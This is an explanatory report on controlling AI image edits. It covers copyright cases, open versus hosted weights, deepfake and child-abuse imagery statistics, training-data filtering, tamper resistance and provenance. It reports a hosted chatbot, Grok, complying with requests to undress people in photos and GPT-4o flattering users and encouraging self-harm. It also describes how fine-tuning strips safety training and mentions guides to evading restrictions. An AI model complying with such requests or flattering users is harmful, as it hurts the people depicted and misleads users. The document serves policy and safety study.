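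The Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control with current technology. To illustrate this, it gave Google's Gemini a prompt describing a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, followed by a long list of photographic terms. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the finely detailed wood in the prompt. The model also supplied details the prompt hadn't specified, including the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat.

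Some commenters compared repeated prompting to the way a painter keeps adding paint until the canvas matches what they imagined. The Authors Guild compared it to spinning a roulette wheel. The Office agreed with the Guild, writing that a user who revises a prompt is "re-rolling" the dice and then accepting the model's interpretation. Hours of effort don't change this, because US copyright protects original expression, not hard work.

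In Vafa and colleagues' copying test, blind rewrites achieved about half the improvement that people did. This suggests that revising a prompt helps partly by giving the user another random draw and partly through something more deliberate. Newer models follow revisions better, and the Copyright Office noted that it might reach a different conclusion if prompts came to control the expressive elements. But it added that software that improves prompts automatically could reduce users' control.

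Chance alone doesn't rule out authorship. Jackson Pollock could not predict where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours, the layers and the movements of his own body. The Office objects to prompts because someone or something else carries out the idea. The law professor Daniel Gervais similarly argued that a person who goes into a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, does not become its author. On this view, picking one of four variants gives the organiser no copyright in the poster.

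Changing parts of an output can count as human control. Tools such as Midjourney's inpainting, which the Copyright Office discusses, can let a user control which individual elements appear and where. The result may qualify for copyright if the user's contribution is creative enough. The Office decides this case by case, and arranging only two or three elements is generally not enough.

### Thirty-five edits and six hundred prompts

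The best-known test of this rule is *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture of a three-eyed face in coloured glass. Kent Keirsey, the head of the image-software company Invoke, generated a picture, then repainted it one area at a time. He made about 35 such edits (PetaPixel, *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection*, 2025) and picked each from several options. Invoke claimed rights only in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the repainted parts.

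The Copyright Office at first refused to register the picture. It changed its decision after seeing a video of the editing process, according to Mondaq's *A Landmark Ruling*, and registered it on 30 January 2025. In *Cheese and AI*, Patry (2025) was sceptical, pointing out that the final picture looks much like the first and the changes took only ten minutes. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) notes that the registration also advertised Invoke's product.

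Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen used more than 600 Midjourney prompts to make it and argues that the program is a creative tool like a camera, as Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* explains. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and he sued. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* reports the Office's view that even refined AI works don't qualify for registration unless applicants limit the claim to their own contributions. The case was still undecided in July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described Allen's request for a judgment.

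The US Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In March 2026 it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture that an AI system had made by itself. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement* (2026) concludes that an AI system can't be an author under US law, but that it is still undecided how much a person using one must contribute.

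A court in Genoa considered a much smaller contribution in November 2026. The case concerned "Italian brainrot", a cast of AI-generated creatures that became popular online and then appeared on toys and trading cards. Two creators and a company that manages their rights asked the court to stop a line of cards, figures and albums. According to *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), their main evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session with six prompts, plus a seventh whose result they had thrown away. The judge found that this did not show authorship. Since 2025, Italian law has protected works made with AI if they result from the author's own intellectual work, so the problem was a lack of proof, not the use of AI. The order is interim, and the creators can still bring a claim for unfair competition.

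The table adds earlier decisions that the Copyright Office describes in its report.

| Work | What the person did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic | Wrote the text and arranged AI images | US registration for text and arrangement, not for the images |
| *Rose Enigma* | Drew a picture and had a model make it realistic | US registration for the drawing still visible in the result |
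| *Suryast* | Supplied a photograph and asked for the style of a Van Gogh painting | US refusal |
| *A Single Piece of American Cheese* | Repainted about 35 areas with a model | US registration for selection, coordination and arrangement |
| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | Wrote more than 600 prompts | US refusal, lawsuit undecided in July 2026 |
| A picture made with Stable Diffusion | Chose over 150 prompts and made later adjustments | Beijing Internet Court in 2023: the user is the author |
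| A brainrot character | Wrote six prompts in about 15 minutes | Genoa court: authorship not shown so far |

The American decisions depend on whether a person's own choices are visible in the result, and the number of prompts matters little. It may matter more in China and Japan. The Beijing court treated the prompts and adjustments as an expression of the user's personality, and Japanese guidelines list the content of the prompts and the number of attempts among the factors to consider.

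### Why authorship and control come apart

These differences between countries show that authorship differs from control. If Allen had made his picture in Beijing, a court might have recognised him as the author, but Midjourney would not have followed his prompts any better.

Many of the most important corrections create no authorship anywhere. When the organiser changes "free of nuts" to "contains peanuts", she prevents harm the notice could have caused, but a fact and two ordinary words are hardly original expression. A designer who rearranges the borders and ornaments on the same notice without reading the text about the satay may well have a copyright claim.

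Someone can also be the author of a result they never checked. The organiser might draw a town hall by hand, have a model turn it into a realistic picture, and publish the picture without looking at it. She would still own the copyright in whatever remains visible of her drawing, even if she didn't know that the model had added a flag to the roof.

Copyright can also cover part of a work, as it does with Keirsey's arrangement of glass pieces, but responsibility for publishing can't be divided that way. If one of the repainted pieces had shown a real person's face, saying that he owned only the arrangement would not have helped him. Liability for harm from an edited output is a separate legal question.

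Getting the desired output also does not give a person the power to decide what others do with it. NPR's *A battle over Italian brainrot could shape who owns AI art* (2026) reports that a young Indonesian made Tung Tung Sahur, one of the best-known brainrot characters, with seven prompts in 15 minutes. A company that represents several brainrot creators argues that the characters may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that their creators should get a share. Tung Tung Sahur's creator may have got exactly the character he wanted, and he could have rejected any version he disliked. But without copyright, he would need some other legal ground to stop a toy company from selling it.

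## What users gain from downloadable weights

The festival organiser's access to the model determines which editing methods she can use. A text box is enough for rewriting a prompt, but not for activation steering. If she has the weights and can run them, she can use activation steering without needing a provider to offer it.

### The access each method needs

| Method | Least access that is enough | How a provider could offer it |
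|---|---|---|
| Written instructions, boxes, structured descriptions | Prompt only, if the model understands them | Many already do |
| Facts corrected in text | Prompt only | Many already do |
| Multiple-choice questions about the picture | Prompt only | Add the questions to its app |
| Pasting original pixels back | Prompt only, plus a graphics program | Restore the pixels automatically |
| Inpainting | Hosted editing tool | Accept a mask with the request |
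| Splitting a picture into layers | Hosted editing tool | Run a layer model for the customer |
| LoRA add-on | Hosted fine-tuning | Load the customer's add-on for each request |
| Image steering, inversion | Weights | Handle the starting noise on its own computers |
| Activation steering, attribute sliders | Weights | Prepare the directions and show a slider |
| Knowledge editing, concept erasure | Weights | Store each customer's changes separately |
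| New training methods such as ACEdit | Weights | Let customers run their own training code |

A provider has its own model's weights, so it could build nearly all of these methods into a hosted product. Black Forest Labs already accepts masks through its API and offers tools that erase an object, extend a picture beyond its edges or remove blur. The erase tool runs on FLUX.2 klein 9B, which anyone can download, so a programmer could build a similar tool without the company's help.

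LoRA suits hosting because its add-ons are small. Add-ons for FLUX.2 klein are typically 10 to 200 megabytes, according to Black Forest Labs, so a provider can store one for each customer and load it when needed.

ACEdit, in the last row, is the hardest method to host. It trains an editor against drift and needs a second model to correct the editor's own repeated output, so a service that accepts only example pictures and a few settings couldn't have run it. Open weights let people use a method before any provider thinks it is worth offering.

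### Keeping a version

A provider decides when a hosted model changes. Black Forest Labs releases its latest improvements first in "preview" versions of two FLUX.2 models and recommends the regular versions for stable use. Customers can avoid some changes by using the regular versions, but the company still decides how long those versions stay available.

The company can also stop offering a service. Its programming interface has functions for using, inspecting and deleting fine-tuned versions of older FLUX models, but its documentation lists no function for training new ones. Customers who already have a fine-tuned model can apparently keep using it but can't train a successor through the interface.

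An organiser who downloaded FLUX.2 klein in early 2026 can still use the same weights, with the same faults, after the release of FLUX 3 Image Klein. They would keep those weights even if Black Forest Labs withdrew the old model.

The software that runs the weights does change. In October 2026, version 0.42.0 of Diffusers, a widely used library for running image models, dropped support for an older version of the Python programming language (Releasebot, *diffusers Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). It also corrected the scaling of some LoRA add-ons for Qwen-Image, so the same weights and add-on may produce a different picture after the update. To keep a version of a model, the organiser therefore has to keep the matching software too.

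But old software can be unsafe. Four days after that release, the Diffusers developers published a patch for a flaw that could let untrusted code run when a model was loaded, despite the setting meant to block it. A provider would install such a patch for its customers, but the organiser has to hear about it and install it herself.

### Getting the same picture again

Some hosted models let users set the seed. Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [pro] Preview* includes an example that sends the closed model a prompt with the seed 1337 to make the result reproducible. The result is reproducible only while the hosted model stays the same, and preview versions are the most likely to change.

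With downloaded weights, a user can hold everything constant, but getting the same picture again requires recording any shortcuts used to speed up generation, as well as the seed and the prompt. NVIDIA's *Speed Up Image Generation with FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) measured how much various shortcuts alter the picture, using LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of visual difference in which 0 means no difference. Reusing results from earlier steps made the base version 1.94 times as fast at 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, with an LPIPS of 0.033. A less precise form of attention saved much less time (1.18 times as fast) and changed the picture more, with an LPIPS of 0.086 for the base version and 0.151 for the faster version.

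FLUX 3 Image Klein was trained on long, detailed descriptions, so a language model first expands the user's short request. This expansion is another source of variation because it may differ from one attempt to the next, so it helps to save the expanded text.

The organiser could edit the saved poster for next year's festival. Repeatability matters more when someone wants to know what caused a difference. If a researcher changes one word of the prompt and keeps everything else constant, any change in the picture comes from that word.

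### Working in private

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 is now on device* (June 2026) announced that new ASUS ProArt laptops would include the smallest FLUX.2 klein model in an app called MuseTree. The model was meant to generate a picture in under five seconds on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, without an internet connection. An event organiser on a train could use it to design a poster for an unannounced headliner without the name leaving her laptop.

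When someone uses a hosted model from Black Forest Labs, the company checks prompts and uploaded pictures before processing them, then checks the result and can withhold it for reasons such as violence or sexual content. Customers have to trust the company to handle this data responsibly. Running the weights locally removes the need for that trust only if the surrounding app doesn't send data elsewhere. Disconnecting the laptop from the internet before starting is a simple precaution.

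### Study and adaptation by outsiders

Outside researchers can do much more with weights than with a hosted model. Lu and colleagues found traces of supposedly erased concepts, and Ong and colleagues predicted the side effects of steering from a model's activations. Both groups relied on open weights. With only a hosted model, they could have collected outputs but not examined how the model produced them. Customers of hosted models may benefit too, because providers can use the published methods.

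Researchers can also change how a model generates images. The *AsymFLUX.2-klein Demo* shows a version of FLUX.2 klein that generates pixels directly instead of working in a latent space. This could help with editing by avoiding the loss of detail in encoding, but the demo only generates images from text, so it is not evidence of better editing.

ACEdit is a more direct example of adapting a model to a task its maker had neglected, in this case long series of edits. Dorfman and colleagues could do this without Black Forest Labs, the model's maker, agreeing that the task mattered.

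The same approach could help with a neglected language. If the festival takes place in a Sorbian-speaking region and the image model gets letters such as "ź" wrong, the organiser could train a LoRA add-on on posters with correct lettering. This would probably not help the model understand Sorbian prompts, because a separate language model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, reads the prompts for FLUX 3 Image Klein. She could write her prompts in German or, with more work, adapt the language model as well.

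### FLUX 3 Image Klein on a home computer

Black Forest Labs released Klein in a base version for fine-tuning and a distilled version trained to need fewer steps. In the company's speed tests, the base version took 50 steps and the distilled one 16. A reduced-precision build runs on NVIDIA graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory.

The model's 5.6 billion weights take up 11.2 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, or 5.6 gigabytes at one byte each. The language model that processes the prompt has about 4 billion more weights. At one byte per weight, the two models need roughly 9.6 gigabytes together, so on an 8-gigabyte graphics card the software has to load them in turn or keep part of them in the computer's ordinary memory. *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (movetheneedle.news, 2026) points out that the 8-gigabyte figure covers only graphics memory and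 that the requirements depend on the configuration.

The distilled version makes a picture of about a million pixels in under nine seconds on an RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card, and in about four seconds on the more powerful RTX 5090.

Fine-tuning takes longer but is also possible at home. Tools for training LoRA add-ons supported Klein from the day it was released. For the earlier FLUX.2 klein, Black Forest Labs estimates that training a LoRA takes one to three hours on a consumer card. Full fine-tuning takes days to weeks, and the company recommends using high-end hardware. These estimates don't include the time needed to collect good examples or test whether the add-on has made the model worse at something else.

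Downloading the weights may not give a user everything in the hosted product. Black Forest Labs lists two extras for its API: prompt upsampling, which expands short requests, and pixel restoration, which keeps unedited areas exactly as they were. According to release notes reproduced by Releasebot, people who download the model can also get prompt upsampling through Diffusers, along with support for bounding boxes and reduced-precision builds.

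The same notes don't mention pixel restoration. Black Forest Labs' announcement doesn't list it among the features of the company's own downloadable code either, although it does list a bounding-box demo. movetheneedle.news describes "a pixel-level editing pipeline" as part of the hosted service. The downloadable code therefore most likely lacks pixel restoration, although its absence from release notes doesn't prove this.

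An experienced user can replace it by drawing a mask and pasting the original pixels back. But a beginner who downloads Klein for more control may get less precise edits than a customer of the hosted version, which costs as little as 0.9 cents per picture.

### Who "users" are

Open weights give control mainly to users who can program, or at least install and troubleshoot specialised software, and who own a suitable graphics card. Saving money is rarely a good reason for anyone else to acquire the skills and hardware, since 200 pictures at 0.9 cents each cost $1.80, far less than a new graphics card.

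Tools made by other people make the models easier to use. The ASUS app handles the installation, though users still need the laptop. *FLUX.2 Klein 4B on Free CPU*, a community project, generates and edits pictures in a web browser without a graphics card, and lets users search for LoRA add-ons that others have trained. Cloudflare's *flux-2-klein-4b* offers the same model on the company's computers. At its listed prices, editing a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture costs about 0.14 cents.

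Each of these shortcuts gives up some of the gains. The browser tool and Cloudflare's service run on somebody else's computers, so they are neither private nor permanent. The ASUS app works offline, but ASUS decides which controls appear in it. Even someone with no technical skill still has a choice of suppliers. If one company removes FLUX.2 klein or a feature that users like, another can offer the same weights. Customers of a closed model can't switch to another supplier once its owner withdraws it.

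A well-designed hosted editor can still give an ordinary person more control over a particular picture. Adobe's *Edit images with Precision Flow (beta)* describes a tool that lets users brush over part of a picture, write what should change and set the strength of the edit between 0.1 and 1. They then use a slider with live previews to choose between subtle and dramatic versions. Someone with downloaded weights could build a similar control, but they would first need a way to vary the strength smoothly, a problem that took Ekin and Gandelsman a research project to solve.

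For an organiser correcting one wrong date on a poster, a hosted editor with a mask is probably the better choice. She can mark the line, see the result and reject it if it is wrong, so downloadable weights would add little. They might suit her better if she made posters every month in a style that the hosted model kept missing, or if the programme had to stay secret.

But hosted access alone doesn't guarantee this kind of control. In *Critical Inconsistency*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer complains that Gemini 3 Pro Image preserves products much better in Google's web app than through its API. The customer suspects that the app automatically creates a mask before calling the model, and asks for a documented way to supply one. This is one person's report and the explanation is a guess, although another customer described a similar problem with an earlier model. With an open-weight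 model, the customer could have added the mask step themselves.

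## What developers and authorities lose when weights are public

A festival organiser who has downloaded a model keeps it even if its developer or an authority wants to change it or take it back.

### Filtering, monitoring, repair and recall

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the powers it would have if it only hosted the model. A host sees every request. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies use this access to check inputs and outputs, identify customers, watch for misuse and enforce their rules.

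| Power | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filter requests | The company's software checks each prompt and result | Users can run the model without the checks |
| Watch for misuse | The company can search its records for patterns | The developer doesn't see what people do with their copies |
| Suspend a user | The company closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Repair a fault | One update reaches everyone | Each user decides whether to install the new version |
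| Withdraw the model | The company switches it off | The developer can stop offering downloads, but existing copies still work |

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. It can't do the same for people who have downloaded gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight language model, which gets more than 3 million downloads a month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

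Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that when many products use the same downloaded model, one flaw can cause related failures in all of them, and that a fix helps only where someone installs it. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models.

Some safeguards are part of the weights, such as a language model's training to refuse dangerous requests. People who download the weights can remove these safeguards. Users can also weaken them by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless examples damaged a model's safety training. An organiser who fine-tunes a language model to write better press releases might therefore make it less safe without noticing.

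Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. Users find prompts that get past filters, and researchers have overridden them through companies' own fine-tuning services. But a company that discovers such a weakness can fix it for all its users.

### Sexual images made without consent

Software that can realistically change someone's clothes in a photograph may also be able to make that person appear naked. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image models from 2022 that people could have misused in this way. OpenAI hosted one of them, DALL-E 2, and filtered sexual pictures from its training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got some sexual content out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular individuals.

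Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights. It came with a licence and a filter for sexual content, but the company couldn't enforce the licence and users could switch off the filter. The training data included pornography and images of child sexual abuse. Within months, people had built tools around the model that could put almost anyone into a sexual image, even someone with only a few ordinary photos online.

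The most careful counts are of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity with legal permission to view such material, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Its page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a two-year total of 15,036, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images must have fallen by about a third. The charity's analysts have seen producers move from images to videos, and they think the open video models released in 2025 may have contributed. The counts depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports, so they don't measure how much material exists.

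These figures don't separate open-weight from hosted tools, but the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for producing this material. In some dark-web forums, offenders warn each other against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because the provider's records could identify them. Some forums ban members who try using such services. Monitoring therefore seems to deter some offenders from using hosted services, even if it never catches them.

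In December 2025, one such forum offered 202 specialised models, including some that imitated identified victims of abuse. Many models of this kind are small LoRA add-ons that run offline and are easy to copy, so they are very hard to remove from circulation.

There is less evidence about images of adults. Kamachee and colleagues searched for ten popular open-weight video models on Reddit and on Civitai, a site where people share models and pictures. They counted sexual content in general, because search results don't show whether the people depicted had consented. On Civitai and an archive of its models, Alibaba's Wan 2.x family made up 41% of the search hits for ordinary models and 62% of the hits for sexual models.

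They also looked at Grok Imagine, a hosted model whose owner deliberately allowed sexual videos. In November 2025 it accounted for 12.7% of the sexual search results on Reddit, 0.58 times its share of the ordinary results. For Wan, an open model, the ratio was 1.39. At that time, open models were more strongly associated with sexual content than this unusually permissive hosted one.

Sites that share models can take them down, which is similar to a recall but less effective. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Users then saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Such bans make a model harder to find but can't delete the copies people already have.

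### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025, a few weeks after Kamachee and colleagues collected their data, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot Grok, a hosted model, to undress people in photos, and it complied. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that ordinary photos posted online were enough. According to an analysis that Kamachee and colleagues cite, Grok produced 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026.

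Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users made and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This number comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and is not an official count. It suggests that many people were willing to make such images on a public social network, and that offenders who avoid hosted services for fear of being traced are only part of the problem.

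X first blamed its users, warning through its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

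xAI announced technical restrictions the same month, but they did not solve the problem. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In a filing for its stock market launch, SpaceX, which owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

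In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against illegal intimate images. Its Grok investigation was still open when it published an update in October. The European Commission was also investigating X under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle wrote that the outcome was still open. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week.

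X and xAI had all the powers of a hosted provider but made little use of them. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports under the Act, and that in one of them it classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She also cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter of that year.

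The case still shows what authorities lose when weights are public. X is a known company, and regulators can fine it and order it to change its service. When xAI restricted Grok in January, the change applied to everyone who used the service, although it had gaps. It would not have affected anyone running Grok's image editor on their own computer. But hosting only makes it possible for authorities to act. After almost a year, neither investigation had led to a published decision, which is far too slow to help someone whose picture is already circulating.

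### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer that plans to publish weights has to build in any lasting protection before release. One way is to keep the model from learning dangerous things. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology knowledge related to weapons. For safety, the study used fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

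The filter had two stages. Software first searched each training document for terms from a list and passed documents with two or more of them to a small classifier, which estimated whether the document was really about the unwanted topic. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was about 8.4% of the main training text. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

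They then trained several language models from scratch, with and without filtering. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the biology test. Their general abilities did not noticeably suffer.

In a more important test, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them further on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps. (In each step, the software adjusts the weights after a small batch of examples.) The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected only after their main training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the later protections but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

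The extra training used about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, since even the harmless test materials cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it gets later. The filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal signals on dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards held up when someone both trained the model further and gave it such passages.

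Later studies suggest filtering can be made stronger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medical knowledge as the stand-in. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because the most capable models are far larger.

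*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that pushed a model away from medical knowledge. Bringing the 1-billion-weight model up to the level of an unfiltered one then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

The reason filtered models resist retraining is less clear. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that a model can become slower to retrain even if nobody removes any knowledge from it. The resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore come partly from how the weights are arranged, and a different kind of further training might overcome it more easily.

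### Filtering in image models

All these experiments dealt with factual knowledge in language models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well against general tendencies, such as writing toxic text, because these don't depend on precise facts from a few documents. Image models pose a further problem because they can combine things they learned separately. Removing illegal pictures from the training data is necessary, but a model that has learned about children and about adult sexuality may still be able to produce abuse images.

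The best evidence on image models comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the first on barely filtered web pictures and removed adult content from the training data for the second. After users complained, it appears to have included sexual pictures again for the third, SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images and user-made variants of each generation.

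| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits for sexual images | More than 179,000 | 128 | At least 300,000 |
| Variants tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual variants per ordinary variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The first two rows exaggerate the effect of filtering. The ratios imply about 76,000 ordinary variants of the first generation but only about 930 of the second, so people used the second generation far less overall. In the third row, which is a fairer comparison, the filtered second generation scored less than half as high as the first.

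The filtering may also have helped make the second generation unpopular. Users complained that it was bad at generating celebrities, artists' styles and sexual content. Such complaints give developers a commercial reason not to filter, even if they know filtering works.

A developer's claim to have filtered its training data means little without details. Alibaba reported in one sentence that it had filtered inappropriate content from Wan's training data, yet Wan became the most popular of the ten video models for sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues asked the company how the filtering worked and got no reply.

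### Training that resists later changes

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to modify. The inventors of such methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that in tests by other researchers, even the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Models that resist longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

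Researchers have made some progress with image models. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual content while still letting the model learn from harmless pictures. Ordinary concept erasure is less durable, since erased concepts can return even after unrelated fine-tuning. But 2,500 steps is a limited obstacle for a determined person with suitable pictures and a good graphics card, and is more likely to stop someone who would give up after a few failed attempts.

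### Testing and staged release

A hosted provider can test its model together with its filters, because users get both. Tse and colleagues argue that anyone publishing weights has to test what the model could do after a skilled person modifies it. A model that is safe enough to host can therefore be too dangerous to publish.

Few developers report testing their models with harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer published results of such tests before release. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten video models and found no report of such tests or of a staged release for any of them. The developers of two said they had filtered sexual content from the training data, one of them only in an email. Five of the licences prohibited sexual images made without consent. Some developers may have done more than they reported, and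 the researchers searched only documents in English.

Testing whether a model can generate child abuse images can be illegal, because a successful test produces a criminal image. The British government plans to let authorised bodies run these tests, but the Internet Watch Foundation points out that companies still have no duty to test models before release.

Staged release lets a developer learn from real use while the developer can still change the model. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI staged the release of its language model GLM-5.3. Security partners tested the model first, then a wider group got access, including through a programming interface. The company published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. They don't report what the early stages found, so the example shows that staged release is practical but not how much harm it prevents.

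A hosted trial of an image editor might reveal the kind of misuse seen with Grok before anyone could download the weights. This would work only if the developer monitored how people used it and was willing to delay the release.

### What one more release adds

The marginal-risk argument judges a release by the harm it adds to what existing tools already make possible. Suppose a company wants to publish a new image editor, and critics warn that people will use it to make sexual images of classmates. The company replies that anyone can already do this by downloading Stable Diffusion or Wan, so keeping the new model private would protect hardly anyone and deprive honest users of its benefits.

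Tse and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. They recommend light checks for models well below the best closed ones, standard tests for models at the same level, and the strictest checks for models that surpass them. Comparing with closed models makes sense because banning a mediocre editor would do little good while better ones are freely available.

Harm depends on cost and effort as well as on what is possible, and the main weakness of the argument is that it makes this easy to overlook. Skilled people could make fake nude photographs with Photoshop long before 2022, but image models let people without those skills make them in minutes.

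Small reductions in effort also add up. Suppose each new release leads 10% more people to make such images. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the number of people making them would be 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the original. Each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, which makes the next one look harmless. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers regularly review the combined effect of successive releases.

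The Grok scandal is strong evidence for this objection. When it began, people had been able to download models capable of sexual deepfakes for more than three years. Grok added little to what was already possible, but it let people make an image by typing a sentence under a photo, without installing anything, and thousands of images an hour followed. An open-weight editor in an equally simple app could have a similar effect, and its developer would be unable to switch it off.

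Kamachee and colleagues make the related argument that safeguards can still help once unsafe models are available. They note that many people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill, and that even modest obstacles may stop them. They compare this to online piracy, where one study found that removing pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Both cases suggest that many people give up when something becomes less convenient, though the comparison is imperfect because a few search engines control what most people find, while one person with a copy of a model can make any number of images.

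The developer of Stable Diffusion 2 filtered its training data, which made the model less useful for generating sexual images, but people who wanted such images could keep using the first generation, which they already had. A safeguard in a new model is likely to prevent more harm if the model is clearly better or easier to use than the alternatives, because people then have a reason to switch.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers can substantially reduce this abuse while still releasing weights openly, and they don't conclude that open-weight models do more harm than good. To judge a particular release, a developer would need to measure how much time, money and skill a misuser needs with existing tools, and how much of each the new model would save. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare new models with existing tools.

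## Tracing edited outputs and assigning responsibility

Because nobody can recall a downloaded model, people harmed by an edited picture usually have to work backwards from the picture. Suppose someone uses an image model to add three rats beside the skewers in a photograph of the satay stall, and the picture spreads through the town's chat groups the night before the festival. The stallholder needs to show that the picture is false and find out who made it. Marks in the file can show that a model changed it, and sometimes which model, but they rarely identify the person who typed the request.

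### Signed edit histories

Provenance is a record of an output's origin and later changes. The leading standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A camera, graphics program or image generator that supports the standard attaches a manifest to the file. The manifest lists what the software did, such as generating or cropping the picture, and can refer to earlier files used to make it.

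The software also calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes. It puts the hash in the manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public certificate.

If the organiser generates her poster, corrects the date and adds a logo, all in software that supports C2PA, the final file can carry a record of all three steps. If someone later changes the date in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the program may drop the manifest or leave an old one whose hash no longer matches the file.

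A valid signature shows who signed the manifest and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the picture is truthful, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene. A missing manifest is weak evidence of forgery, since most genuine pictures have none. Signing therefore helps the organiser prove that a festival notice is hers, but it is much less help in exposing a forger, who has no reason to keep a manifest.

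### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is a pattern of pixel changes that people can't see but a detector can read. A screenshot loses the manifest but usually keeps the watermark. However, a watermark holds far less information than a manifest, typically enough for an identifier but not for an edit history.

Suppose a generator hides the same 64 bits in every picture. The detector reads 64 bits from any picture and counts how many match the hidden ones. An unmarked picture matches about 32 by chance. If the detector requires at least 50 matches, about one unmarked picture in 280,000 will pass.

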